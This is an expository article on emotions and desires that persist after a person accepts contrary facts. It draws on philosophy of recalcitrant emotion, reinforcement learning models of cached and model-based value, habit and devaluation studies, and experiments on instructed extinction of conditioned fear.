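# Desires and emotions that persist despite known contrary facts

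## Desires and emotions that outlast belief in the facts against them

People often continue to fear, crave or dislike something after accepting facts that give them reason not to. Philosophers call such emotions and desires recalcitrant. Psychologists study them by teaching volunteers a fear or a liking, giving them information that ought to undo it, and measuring what remains. Work in both fields bears on when information weakens a learned desire or aversion.

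The stock example is a fear of dogs. In Benbaji's *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013), a dog bit Jane when she was a child, and she cannot stop fearing dogs, even Fido, a puppy she knows to be harmless. *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)* (D'Arms and Jacobson, 2003) gives the usual definition of a recalcitrant emotion as one that exists "despite the agent's making a judgment that is in tension with it". Cases like Jane's pose a difficulty for the theory that fearing a dog is simply judging it dangerous, and philosophers still dispute how to explain them.

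As worded, the definition would cover a fright that lasts one second. Grzankowski (2020), in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, imagines someone who turns a corner and is frightened by a large, brightly coloured snake, then recognises it as a harmless species that mimics a venomous one and calms down. The fear conflicts with the person's judgement only for a moment before it fades, so Grzankowski does not count it as recalcitrant. Majeed makes the same distinction in a post for the iCog blog, excluding a passenger whose fear fades once she notices that it clashes with her judgement but counting one who stays afraid while she keeps thinking "I know this is safe".

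Desires can persist in the same way. In February 2022, a batch of cocaine in Buenos Aires contained traces of carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid. Twenty-four people died and another seventy went to hospital in critical condition. Three survivors were back in hospital the day after their discharge because they had used leftovers from the same batch. In *Recalcitrant Desires in Addiction*, Burdman assumes that these three were addicted and understood what had happened to them. He finds it more puzzling that they still wanted this drug than that they gave in to the desire.

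Burdman contrasts addictive desires with desires that change as one would expect. Emilio loved hunting as a boy, came to think it wrong, and gradually lost the inclination. Ann longed to go to heavy metal concerts until she had been to a few and hated them. An addictive desire often persists despite both contrary judgement and bad experience. Burdman is describing standing desires, which are lasting dispositions to feel an urge from time to time, whereas D'Arms and Jacobson's definition applies to single bouts of emotion. Burdman also treats recalcitrance as a matter of degree.

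A desire or emotion is recalcitrant only if it persists even though the person sincerely accepts a fact that counts against it.

People fail to accept the facts more often than one might think. Police in the Buenos Aires case recorded a caller who had just heard that two acquaintances had ended up in hospital. The caller still asked for a share of the drug, saying "in my case, it's gonna be fine". Because the caller disbelieved the risk to themselves, their desire raises no puzzle. Burdman also cites a 1987 study in which heavy coffee drinkers were much more reluctant than others to believe medical reports against caffeine. But disbelief does not account for everyone. In a separate paper, *The role of attentional biases in addictive decision-making*, Burdman notes that some people with addiction lack insight into its consequences, while many others see the harm quite clearly. D'Arms and Jacobson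 argue against the idea that people with phobias secretly believe in the danger, because their behaviour as a whole looks less like that of an ordinary frightened person than their avoidance alone suggests.

Whether a known fact counts against a state is easiest to settle for fear, since Fido's harmlessness is a direct reason not to fear him. Even with fear, it can be unclear what the person is afraid of. D'Arms and Jacobson point out that someone who panics on aeroplanes may be afraid of the panic, which is real, and accident statistics do not count against that fear. Desires are harder to assess, because wanting a cigarette does not contradict the fact that smoking shortens life. It conflicts only with the further judgement that smoking is bad for the smoker on the whole, and Burdman grants that the demand for consistency is much weaker between desires and such judgements than among beliefs.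 A smoker's craving is therefore a less clear case of irrationality than Jane's fear, though it may be just as persistent.

### Desires for means and desires for ends

Many desires end easily once a person learns the relevant facts. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, describes an investor who wants shares in the company Megamotors because she wants money and believes the shares will pay. Once she learns that the price is about to crash, she has no reason left to want them. Her desire is instrumental, meaning that she wants the shares as a means to money, so it should end when she stops believing they will make her any.

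An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists pleasure, the welfare of one's children and the success of a favourite team as likely examples. Some intrinsic desires may be innate, but others, such as wanting a particular hockey club to win, are acquired. The entry includes a proposal by the philosopher Timothy Schroeder that people acquire them by association. An infant wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's presence regularly comes before both. The infant may work out that she is useful and want her as a means. Whether or not it does, reward-based learning will tend to make it want her presence for its own sake.

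Hubin imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap and then enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. She then learns that the water is off. If her desire were purely instrumental, and she wanted to turn the tap only to get a drink, she should now lose it. But if she wants to turn the tap for its own sake, her desire doesn't depend on the water being on. Hubin stresses that which kind of desire she has depends on how it now relates to her other beliefs and desires, and that its history doesn't settle the question. Many desires are of both kinds at once, as when a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep. Facts could remove the instrumental part of such a desire and leave the rest, and from outside it would look as if they had only weakened the desire.

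### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

The moral philosopher Richard Brandt thought that facts could change intrinsic desires as well. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt called a desire irrational if it could not survive this procedure, and rational if it would survive or be produced by it. Hubin gives the example of the wish for children, which would be irrational if it disappeared after repeated, vivid thoughts of dirty nappies and sleepless nights.

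Despite its name, Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" is a process of reflecting on information, not a treatment that clinicians offer. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt excluded the prestige of a therapist, evaluative language, reward and punishment, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), the information is whatever the science of the day makes available, and a person takes it in vividly when they are alert, consider it in detail and do not doubt it.

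Brandt used the psychology of conditioning, the learning of responses by association, to explain why picturing a fact should weaken a desire that rests on no belief. As Piper describes it in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a neutral experience that keeps occurring alongside a pleasant one becomes attractive, and the attraction spreads to similar things. Unlearning can happen when the once-neutral experience begins to come with something unpleasant, or when the pleasant thing stops coming. It can also happen through discrimination, in which people remind themselves how the thing they like differs from things that merely resemble it. Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that discrimination mattered most to Brandt's argument because a person can do it just by thinking. Her example is an adult who craves condensed milk because it went with being nurtured in infancy.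 Reflecting on the difference between milk and nurture ought to shrink the craving. Jane's case fits the same pattern, since Fido is not the dog that bit her.

Brandt stated his psychological generalisations openly and gave evidence for them where he could, so experiments can prove him wrong. He also saw that a loose version of the theory would condemn nearly every learned liking, including a fondness for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother, since reflection could conceivably weaken any of them. He therefore called a desire irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders would actually diminish it. Piper replies that "would actually" still describes an imagined case, and that Brandt has therefore gained nothing. This seems too quick, because whether sugar would dissolve in water is also a question about an imagined case, and one can find out by dropping some in.

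Her other, more serious doubt is that reflecting on a poor childhood may strengthen a person's desire for wealth by giving them grounds to congratulate themselves, or that the desire may be too deep-seated for reflection to remove.

Brandt conceded that some desires are learned so firmly at an early age that they may resist extinction by any method, and by his definition these desires count as rational. Sennett finds that absurd, because the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the dangers, or of an alcoholic who has already lost family, job and friends, would then be rational. Hubin objects that a desire can fail to survive exposure to the facts without being irrational. His own taste for tripe might not survive repeated vivid thoughts of where tripe comes from, but that would show only that he is squeamish, and would give him no reason not to eat it. Both objections count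 against Brandt's use of "rational", but not against his empirical claim that repeated and vivid exposure to facts extinguishes some learned desires.

Sennett objects to that claim on different grounds. Brandt took his evidence from therapies that work, but many of those combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, and the information may have no effect without them. It is also not obvious that repetition and good timing count as part of the information. A proper test would have to vary what people know while keeping the rest of their treatment the same.

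### How psychologists teach a fear and measure it

Experiments on learned fear come close to such a test. *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning* (Luck and Lipp, 2016) describes a typical one. A participant sees a picture, the conditioned stimulus (CS), and then receives an unpleasant electric shock, the unconditioned stimulus (US). After several pairings, the picture alone produces signs of fear. Most designs add a second picture that the shock never follows. Researchers call the paired picture CS+ and the unpaired one CS-. They measure learning as the difference between the responses to the two, because a person receiving shocks may react more strongly to everything.

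Extinction is the weakening of a learned fear response when the cue that predicted a shock (the CS+) keeps appearing without the shock. It is often temporary, apparently because it adds a new memory and leaves the old one in place. Fear can return after time passes (spontaneous recovery), in a different setting (renewal), or after the shock occurs again without warning (reinstatement).

What counts as a sign of fear depends on the instrument, and researchers use several:

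- Stated expectancy is how likely the participant thinks the US is to follow. Experimenters ask on each trial, or once at the end to check that people noticed the pairing.
- Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system activates the sweat glands. It reflects attention to the picture in the first few seconds and anticipation of the US after that. It shows the same pattern when the expected event is not unpleasant, so it is no specific sign of fear.
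- Startle is the strength of the blink reflex. People blink harder when something startles them during an unpleasant picture and less hard during a pleasant one, provided the picture is arousing. The reflex is not under deliberate control. Researchers disagree over whether only the anticipation of something unpleasant strengthens it.
- Rated valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the participant finds the picture. Ratings taken after the session can mislead, because the change of setting may itself bring the dislike back.
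- Behaviour includes avoidance and movements such as pulling a finger away from the place where the shock comes.

One of these measures can change while another persists in the same person. Luck and Lipp describe a 2013 experiment by Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt, who trained two groups and then told one of them that the US would not occur again. In the informed group, the CS+ no longer raised expectancy or skin conductance above the level for the CS-. The difference in startle remained on the first trial after the announcement but was gone by the third. In the uninformed group, it lasted through eleven trials. In Luck and Lipp's own 2015 experiments, the same kind of announcement immediately removed the differences in skin conductance and startle, but participants still rated the CS+ as less pleasant than the CS-.

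Part of the disagreement is technical. Luck and Lipp also report data in which an effect of the announcement appeared when they scored early and late skin responses separately, but disappeared when they scored only the largest response in the whole interval. More of the disagreement arises because the instruments measure different things. A person can stop expecting a shock and still dislike the picture that used to precede it. This matters for Brandt because expectancy is a belief, and skin conductance largely follows anticipation. If both fall after an announcement, that may show only that the participant believed it. Rated valence is closer to a measure of aversion to the picture itself.

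How a person learns a fact also matters. People can learn a fear by suffering the event, by watching someone else show fear, or by hearing that the event is coming, and they can lose a fear in different ways too. Jane's neighbour could tell her that Fido has never bitten anyone. Jane could spend a month of afternoons with Fido and come to no harm. Or the neighbour could serve Jane's favourite cake whenever Fido enters the room, which is retraining and might work even if Jane learned nothing new about dogs. Each of these might leave her believing that Fido is harmless, so a drop in fear after the month of afternoons does not show that the belief caused it. Brandt's procedure is hard to classify as either hearing or experience, since repeatedly picturing a harmless Fido is rather like a run of extinction trials in the imagination.

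To separate the effect of the information from that of experience, experimenters measure the response to the first CS+ (the conditioned picture) after the announcement. Participants have had no new experience of the picture by then, so if their response is lower than that of a group given equal attention but no news, Luck and Lipp attribute the difference to the information alone. A faster decline over later trials reflects both the information and the new experience.

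## How the brain stores learned value and when a new fact changes it

How much a new fact can reduce a person's fear depends on what they stored when they learned to be afraid. If the bite taught Jane to predict that dogs attack people, then hearing that Fido has never attacked anyone is directly relevant to that prediction. But the bite may instead have left something closer to a score, which marks dogs as bad without recording why. Researchers describe both possibilities using reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment.

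### Learning from prediction errors

The simplest rule dates from 1972 and bears the names of its inventors, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner. Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, set it out as follows. A cue has a value, V, which sums up the good or bad that the learner expects to follow it. When the outcome arrives, the learner compares its size, R, with V. The gap is the prediction error, and V moves part of the way to close it:

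new V = old V + α × (R − old V)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far V moves after each outcome. Bad outcomes normally count as negative, but to simplify the arithmetic, V here measures threat, so a shock is 1 and no shock is 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, a picture's V rises from 0 to 0.3 after the first shock, 0.51 after the second and 0.66 after the third. Learning slows as the shock becomes less surprising and stops when the person fully expects it.

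This rule handles one cue and one outcome. Temporal-difference learning extends it to sequences by letting each cue learn from the value of whatever comes next:

prediction error = R + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here γ discounts later events slightly. Suppose there is no discount, and Jane hears a collar jingle, then sees a dog, then gets bitten. After the first bite the dog's value is 0.3 and the jingle's is still 0, because the dog had no value yet when the jingle led to it. After the second bite the dog's value is 0.51 and the jingle's is 0.09. Unlearning also works backwards, so the earliest warning signs lose their value last. If both values have reached 1 and a dog then proves harmless, the dog's value falls to 0.7 while the jingle's stays at 1. The jingle's value falls only after a second harmless dog, to 0.91.

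### Cached and model-based value

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan use the term "caching" for storing value as a single number attached to a cue or an action. The number is quick to look up. Temporal-difference learning, which produces such values, gives a good account of dopamine neurons, whose response moves from a reward to the cues that predict it. But a cached value doesn't record what the outcome was, so Daw and colleagues describe it as "insensitive even to known changes in outcome value". If the outcome's worth changes, the number stays the same until the learner goes through the experience again.

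In model-based valuation, a person works out how good or bad something is at the moment of choosing, by following the chain of consequences they expect from it. A change to one link alters every value that depends on it. Kool et al. (2018) note that this flexible method takes more time and effort than looking up a stored value.

Berwian and colleagues give the example of an employee who has made a mistake and fears being fired for it. An earlier boss punished mistakes, but the present one has said that owning up carries no personal penalty, and a colleague who did so kept their job. Once the employee understands this, the model-based value of confessing rises immediately. The cached value still reflects the earlier boss, so the employee may stay afraid and say nothing. On this account, the employee sincerely believes the present boss, but that belief doesn't affect the fear.

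The difference is easiest to see in numbers. Take a volunteer for whom a picture has reached a threat value of 1 on both counts. The experimenter says that the shock is off for good, and the volunteer believes it. Daw and colleagues let whichever system is more certain settle the matter alone, but they allow that the brain might instead take a weighted average. With equal weights, the response would go like this:

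| Moment | Model-based value | Cached value | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the announcement, before the next picture | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| After one safe trial | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| After two safe trials | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| After three safe trials | 0 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The announcement halves the response, and experience has to remove the rest. The weights are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If model-based value carried nine tenths of the weight, only 0.1 of the response would remain after the announcement, and an experimenter could easily miss it. If it carried one tenth, 0.9 would remain and the announcement would seem to have failed. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a weighted sum to give simulated characters believable habits, and shifts the weight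 towards habit when a character is stressed or tired.

If the volunteer goes home after the announcement and never sees the picture again, there are no safe trials and so no prediction errors, and the response stays at 0.50 indefinitely. Someone like Jane who crosses the road to avoid dogs is in the same position, however many reassuring facts she learns.

Berwian and colleagues suggest that vividly imagining a scene that includes the new information could substitute for experience and train the cached value. The employee, for example, would imagine the conversation with the boss going well. This would explain how Brandt's procedure of repeated, vivid reflection works and why he was right to ask for more than belief. There is experimental evidence that mental simulation affects people's later decisions, but Berwian and colleagues offer its use in therapy as a hypothesis to test.

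### Testing whether an action depends on its outcome

Psychologists disagreed about what animals learn from reward long before the computational models existed. Edward Tolman held that a rat learns what pressing a lever will bring, while Edward Thorndike held that reward only strengthens the rat's tendency to press. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that if the rat no longer wants the food, Tolman's theory predicts it will press less, and Thorndike's predicts it will keep pressing as before.

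The outcome devaluation test separates them. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. They then make the pellets worthless to the rat while it is away from the lever, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets, so it cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings.

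Both theories are right, but at different stages of training. Daw and colleagues review experiments in which moderately trained rats pressed much less for devalued food, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Psychologists in this field call this persistent pressing a habit. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum don't form the habit, so they respond to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. This is good evidence that the two kinds of control are at least partly physically separate.

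Daw and colleagues explain the change by how reliable each kind of value is. Model-based estimates make better use of limited experience, because one new observation immediately affects every value that depends on it, whereas its effect on cached values spreads back one step at a time. With long training, cached values become more reliable, and small errors in working through a chain of consequences matter more. This also fits two exceptions. Rats that have two different actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training, since their experience is divided between the actions. Poking their noses into the food tray also stays sensitive, since it is the last step before eating and its consequences need almost no working out, though the evidence for this exception is weaker.

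Everyday life seems full of human equivalents. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) retell the story of a professor who heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. But such habits have been very hard to create in a laboratory. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten to excess, while people with one day's practice cut back. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five failed attempts to show an effect of overtraining in healthy people. No experiment other than Tricomi's had shown one by then.

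In the first experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to prevent a shock to the wrist on the same side. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Pressing to protect that wrist fell by an average of 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the wrist still at risk, and longer practice made no reliable difference. The second experiment used unpleasant noises instead of shocks, and people who had 96 trials with each signal adjusted as well as those who had four. The third used coins that lost their value in a pretend stock market crash.

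The last two repeated Tricomi's procedure in New York and Amsterdam. People in the three-day groups pressed an average of 8,642 and 11,407 times before the test, and responded to devaluation as much as those who had trained for one day. The Amsterdam team then asked participants to respond quickly, and only for the snack they still wanted. Over 27 brief showings of each signal, participants averaged about 22 presses for that snack and fewer than three for the other.

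When healthy people learned that an action had become pointless, they mostly stopped doing it, even after thousands of repetitions. In all five experiments, however, people still made some responses for devalued outcomes, most of all in the two snack experiments. De Wit and colleagues think this may be habit, but it did not grow with practice as a habit should. The researchers also warn that their training may have been too short to form habits, since a diary study found that a new everyday habit took 66 days to form on average.

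Other work suggests that people may have habits that they can normally override through deliberate control. In *Taxing working memory shifts the balance from goals to stimulus-response habits* (2022), van Timmeren, Watson and colleagues gave half their participants something to hold in mind during the test. Those participants more often failed to hold back a response to a signal for a devalued outcome. *Kicking the habit* (2018), by contrast, argues that some apparently habitual responses in earlier experiments came from what participants knew about the outcomes. The same uncertainty affects habit theories of addiction, because a person who keeps responding for a worthless reward may have a strong habit or weak deliberate control.

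Pressing a pedal is also a limited measure of fear or desire, because a student can decide not to press and still flinch when the signal appears. Berwian and colleagues describe learned responses such as sweating and a racing heart as automatic and very hard to override. Jane's trouble is more like these responses than like pressing a pedal.

### Extinction as a second memory

The worked example above can't explain spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a picture whose value has fallen to nearly 0 can become frightening again only if another shock follows it, but all three effects occur without a shock following the picture.

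The psychologist Mark Bouton attributed three ways an extinguished fear can return to how people choose between the original memory and the one that extinction adds. After extinction, the cue is like a word with two meanings, and people use the context to tell which applies. The newer meaning, that the cue is safe, depends more on context than the original. A volunteer who learned to fear a picture in one room and lost the fear in another may feel it again back in the first room, because the safe memory is tied to the second (renewal). Time is also a kind of context, so the safe memory is harder to retrieve a month later (spontaneous recovery). A few shocks without the picture can make the surroundings seem dangerous again, which brings back the picture's original meaning (reinstatement). Berwian and colleagues call context learning the most prominent explanation of renewal and reinstatement,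 while spontaneous recovery has several competing explanations.

The same idea can be stated in terms of latent causes, which are hidden situations that the learner supposes to be behind events, such as "the experiment is running" or "the machine is off". The learner stores a separate value for the cue in each situation. When the shock fails to arrive, the learner can revise the old value or conclude that the situation has changed. Learners usually do some of both, in proportion to how likely each explanation seems. Suppose the volunteer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a new, safe situation has begun and a 20 per cent chance that the old one continues. The learning rate for the old value then falls from 0.3 to 0.06, and three safe trials lower that value only from 1 to 0.83. The volunteer looks calm because the safe situation seems to be in force, but most of the old fear can return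 if something suggests that the dangerous situation is back.

Large surprises tend to make people infer a new situation, whereas milder ones are more likely to revise the old value. Fear that fades quickly may therefore be more likely to return than fear that fades slowly. Telling people that the shock has been turned off also gives them good reason to conclude that the situation has changed. This might calm them immediately but keep the safe trials that follow from weakening the old fear. The theory doesn't require this outcome, which depends on how people interpret the announcement, but the possibility means that a fall in fear after good news isn't enough to show that the old fear has gone.

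### A salty cue that became attractive

In the examples so far, a cue's value changed through new experience or new beliefs. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) changed a cue's value by altering the body. They taught 12 rats to expect a squirt of salt solution, delivered through a tube into the mouth, when a particular metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats found it disgusting. They learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar water, which they liked, and a third by nothing.

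After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without any salt. The first time it appeared, the rats hurried over to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the injections had not simply made them more active or keener on levers. They did not taste the salt until later that day, and they now showed signs of enjoying it. When their salt levels had recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

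The lever acquired what Robinson and Berridge call "wanting", or incentive salience, which is a motivational pull triggered by a cue. The quotation marks distinguish it from conscious desire and from pleasure. They model its changes with an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adds the logarithm of a bodily factor, κ (kappa), to the cue's learned value. When the animal is in the same state as when it learned, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the cue keeps its learned value. If the learned value is −1 and a strong need raises κ to about 7.4, whose natural logarithm is 2, the cue's value becomes +1. The equation needs some restriction, because if the same κ applied to every cue, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too.

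Neither kind of value, as described so far, explains this result. The cached value of the salt lever was negative, and nothing had happened to change it. A model-based calculation would have predicted salt correctly, but it would still have given salt a negative value if it relied on how salt had tasted in the past. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the lever must have brought to mind the coming saltiness separately from how good or bad it had been, and that the rat's present bodily state then gave that saltiness a new value. They regard this as a form of model-based evaluation that works for simple cues as well as for planned actions. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a similar mechanism to an ordinary reinforcement learner by including a measure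 of how far the body is from its balanced state.

How the brain does this is less clear. Robinson and Berridge found that reward circuits, including areas that dopamine neurons supply, were most active when the lever and the salt shortage occurred together. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main structures in those circuits, did not reduce the animals' appetite for salt. That experiment concerned salt itself rather than a cue for it, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

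The experiment shows that even a strong learned aversion can reverse without relearning. The rats' need for salt had changed, but they had learned nothing new about the lever or the salt, so the result does not show that information can reverse an aversion. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier studies in which salt-deprived rats often failed to perform an action that had previously earned salt until they had tasted salt again while deprived. The instant change may therefore be limited to cues that are themselves attractive or repellent.

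Dayan and Berridge also question the usual reading of devaluation experiments, because an outcome's identity matters. They suggest that after long training an animal's idea of the outcome may become blurred, so that a cue for watermelon calls up only "something juicy and pleasant". Making the animal ill after it eats watermelon would then leave its response to the cue unchanged, even if the response still depended on an expected outcome. In their human example, someone walking through London smells food cooking and feels hungry without knowing what it is. A newspaper report that street food in London is unhygienic might reduce the attraction, because it applies to the whole category. If they are right, information could change some responses that look like unthinking habits, provided it concerns the outcome as the person represents it.

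## Telling people that a learned danger is over

When someone fears a picture because it used to come before a shock, an experimenter can tell them that the shocks have stopped. Psychologists call this instructed extinction and have studied it since 1937. It usually calms people, but some signs of fear fade sooner than others, and the fear often returns by the next day.

### A typical experiment

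Luck and Lipp (2015), in *To remove or not to remove?*, tested 78 students, who each wore a shock electrode on one forearm. The shock was set to feel unpleasant but not painful. During training, two photographs of men with neutral expressions appeared eight times each. Every appearance of one face ended with a shock, while the other face was never paired with one. The students rated each face on a dial as soon as it appeared, while electrodes on the other hand recorded their skin conductance.

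After training, the experimenter came in, said that the session was halfway through and pretended to check the electrodes. For the control group, the experimenter took off the shock electrode, put it back on and said nothing about shocks. The "electrode on" group had the same check, but the experimenter also told them that there would be no more shocks. The experimenter told the "electrode off" group the same thing and took the shock electrode away. Everyone then saw both faces eight more times without shocks.

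The interruption seems to have made the control group more alert, since their earliest skin responses to the safe face grew. Their later responses, which reflect anticipation of the shock, were still larger for the shock face the first time it reappeared. The two informed groups no longer showed this difference, whether or not the electrode was still attached, so the news had calmed them, not just the relief of losing the electrode. Yet all three groups still rated the shock face as less pleasant than the safe face, and the informed students disliked it as much as the controls did.

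On a questionnaire, seven of the 30 students in the "electrode on" group and two of the 24 in the "electrode off" group said they had not believed the announcement. These nine appeared to react more strongly to the safe face, though they were too few for a statistical test. Some students told the experimenters that they had expected the shocks to switch to that face. In a small group, a few sceptics can make an announcement look less effective than it is for people who believe it.

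### Fear learned from words alone

Words can also create a fear. In 1937, Cook and Harris told people that a shock would follow a green light, and the light then raised their skin conductance although no shock had ever followed it. In *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning*, Mertens, Boddez and colleagues list similar results with shapes, faces, nonsense words and pictures of unknown animals. The effects appear in heart rate and startle as well as in what people report. Bublatzky and Schupp warned people that shocks would come with one category of pictures (pleasant, neutral or unpleasant), then showed them 60 pictures. No shocks came, but people responded to every picture in the threatened category. Beliefs about a danger can therefore affect people's bodies as well as what they say, even when they have not experienced that danger.

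Fear learned from a description may differ from fear learned by experiencing or watching the danger. In 2004, Olsson and Phelps compared three ways of learning that a particular face meant a shock. Some participants received the shocks themselves, some watched a film of another person receiving them, and some were only told about them. When the faces were in plain view, all three groups showed similar skin responses. The experimenters also flashed each face very briefly and immediately covered it with another image, which is meant to stop people from consciously seeing the face. Participants who had felt or watched the shocks still responded to the dangerous face, but those who had only been told about them did not.

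One explanation is that a person who has only heard about a danger must recognise the cue and recall the warning before becoming afraid, whereas someone who has experienced the danger can become afraid without doing either. Mertens and colleagues conclude more cautiously that fear from instructions may be less robust when the cue is hard to see. In Olsson and Phelps's experiment, participants who had learned of the threat from a warning kept responding after hearing that it was over, even though a fear that rests on a warning should vanish when the warning is withdrawn. Luck and Lipp give this result little weight because the experiment was not designed to test for it.

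### Anticipation, startle and dislike

Cook and Harris also ran the first instructed extinction experiment. After 30 pairings of a cue with shock, people who heard that the shocks were over sweated much less at the cue than people who did not. A year later, Mowrer reported that removing and reattaching the shock electrode could switch the response off and on.

These early experiments had no safe cue for comparison, so the announcement might have reduced general jumpiness rather than fear of the tone itself. In 1960, Silverman tested this by giving some people shocks that were not paired with the tone. The announcement reduced their responses to the tone too. It also reduced responses in people who had received the shock soon after the tone, but not when the gap was longer.

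In their 2016 review, Luck and Lipp find that announcing that the danger is over nearly always reduces skin conductance or makes it fade faster, and has similar effects on heart rate and on pulling a finger away from a shock. Results differ on whether the change is immediate. In 1963, Grings and Lockhart found an immediate change whether people had received nine shocks or 36. The same year, Wickens, Allen and Hill found that the first response after the announcement was unchanged, but that responses declined faster over the following trials. Luck and Lipp suspect that some of the disagreement comes from people who did not believe the announcement.

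People seem to need a little experience of safety, as well as the news that the danger is over, before their startle response fades. In the experiment described earlier, from Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt (2012), *Instructed extinction differentially affects the emotional and cognitive expression of associative fear memory*, startle outlasted expectancy by a couple of trials. They argue that fear learning involves two processes, since a single one should have changed all the measures together. By contrast, Luck and Lipp (2015), in *A potential pathway to the relapse of fear?*, report that startle fell at once. But they first measured it on the second showing of each picture, so they would have missed a lag of one trial.

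Wendt, Hufenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of verbal instructions and physical threat removal prior to extinction training*, tested 120 students and could follow the lag more closely. Startle stayed above its final level for five trials in students who were told nothing, three in those told the danger was over, and two in those who also had the electrode removed. Skin conductance was low from the first trial in both informed groups. In terms of the earlier worked example, skin conductance behaves as if it depended almost entirely on model-based value, while startle retains some cached value that a few safe trials remove. Wendt and colleagues mention that the measures may instead differ because the threat is nearer when startle is measured, and not because they draw on separate memories. They provoke the startle with a noise late in each picture, close to when a shock would come,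 whereas skin conductance responds to the picture's arrival.

Dislike lasts longest, as Luck and Lipp's ratings showed. To check whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, Luck and Lipp described the procedure in detail to a separate group and asked them to predict the result. This group predicted the opposite, that the dislike would fade and the bodily responses would continue.

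The evidence from other laboratories is less firm. Wendt and colleagues found no significant effect of the announcement on ratings, but they also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. After extinction, the Bayes factor in favour of a remaining difference in dislike was about 29 among students who had heard nothing, but only about 3 or 4 among those who had heard the announcement. A direct comparison of the groups gave slight support for an effect of the announcement, so the experiment can't confirm that the announcement leaves dislike unchanged.

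If the dislike persists after people learn that no more shocks are coming, it may not conflict with what they have learned. The announcement tells them nothing about the man in the photograph, so they can believe it and still dislike his face. *Verbal instructions targeting valence alter negative conditional stimulus evaluations* (Luck and Lipp, 2017) tested instructions about the pleasantness of the picture itself, and these did change people's ratings, so it matters which fact people are told.

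Dislike that survives an announcement may also affect whether fear returns. People who still dislike the picture after extinction tend to show more fear when they receive another shock. In the 2017 experiment, however, using instructions to change people's ratings of the picture did not reduce this returning fear, so the dislike may accompany a lasting fear without causing it. But Luck and Lipp's review cites an experiment by Zbozinek, Holmes and Craske in which a different way of reducing dislike also reduced the return of fear.

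### Brain regions that follow the news

If part of a learned fear depends on experience, some brain activity might still reflect past shocks after a person is told that the danger has moved. Atlas et al. looked for such activity in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex* (2016). Volunteers in a scanner saw two angry faces, and about a third of the showings of one face ended with a mild shock. The faces swapped roles three times. The informed group was told about each swap when it happened, and the uninformed group had to work it out from the shocks.

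Atlas (2023) explains in *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* that swapping the faces separates the effects of knowledge and experience. A response depends on knowledge if it changes as soon as people hear about the swap, and on experience if it continues to reflect the old arrangement.

Atlas et al. added a number, ρ (rho), to the Rescorla-Wagner rule to represent the effect of the announcement. A ρ of 1 means the announcement fully swaps the values of the two faces, and a ρ of 0 means it has no effect, so the values change only through later outcomes. The best-fitting ρ was 0.943 for the informed group's skin responses and 0 for the uninformed group's.

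Activity in the striatum and the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, which are involved in learning the value of things, also switched when the informed group heard about a swap. In both groups, activity in the amygdala, which is important for learning about threats, followed the shocks people had actually received. The amygdala's lingering response to the old danger was strongest in people whose skin responses changed least after they heard about the swap.

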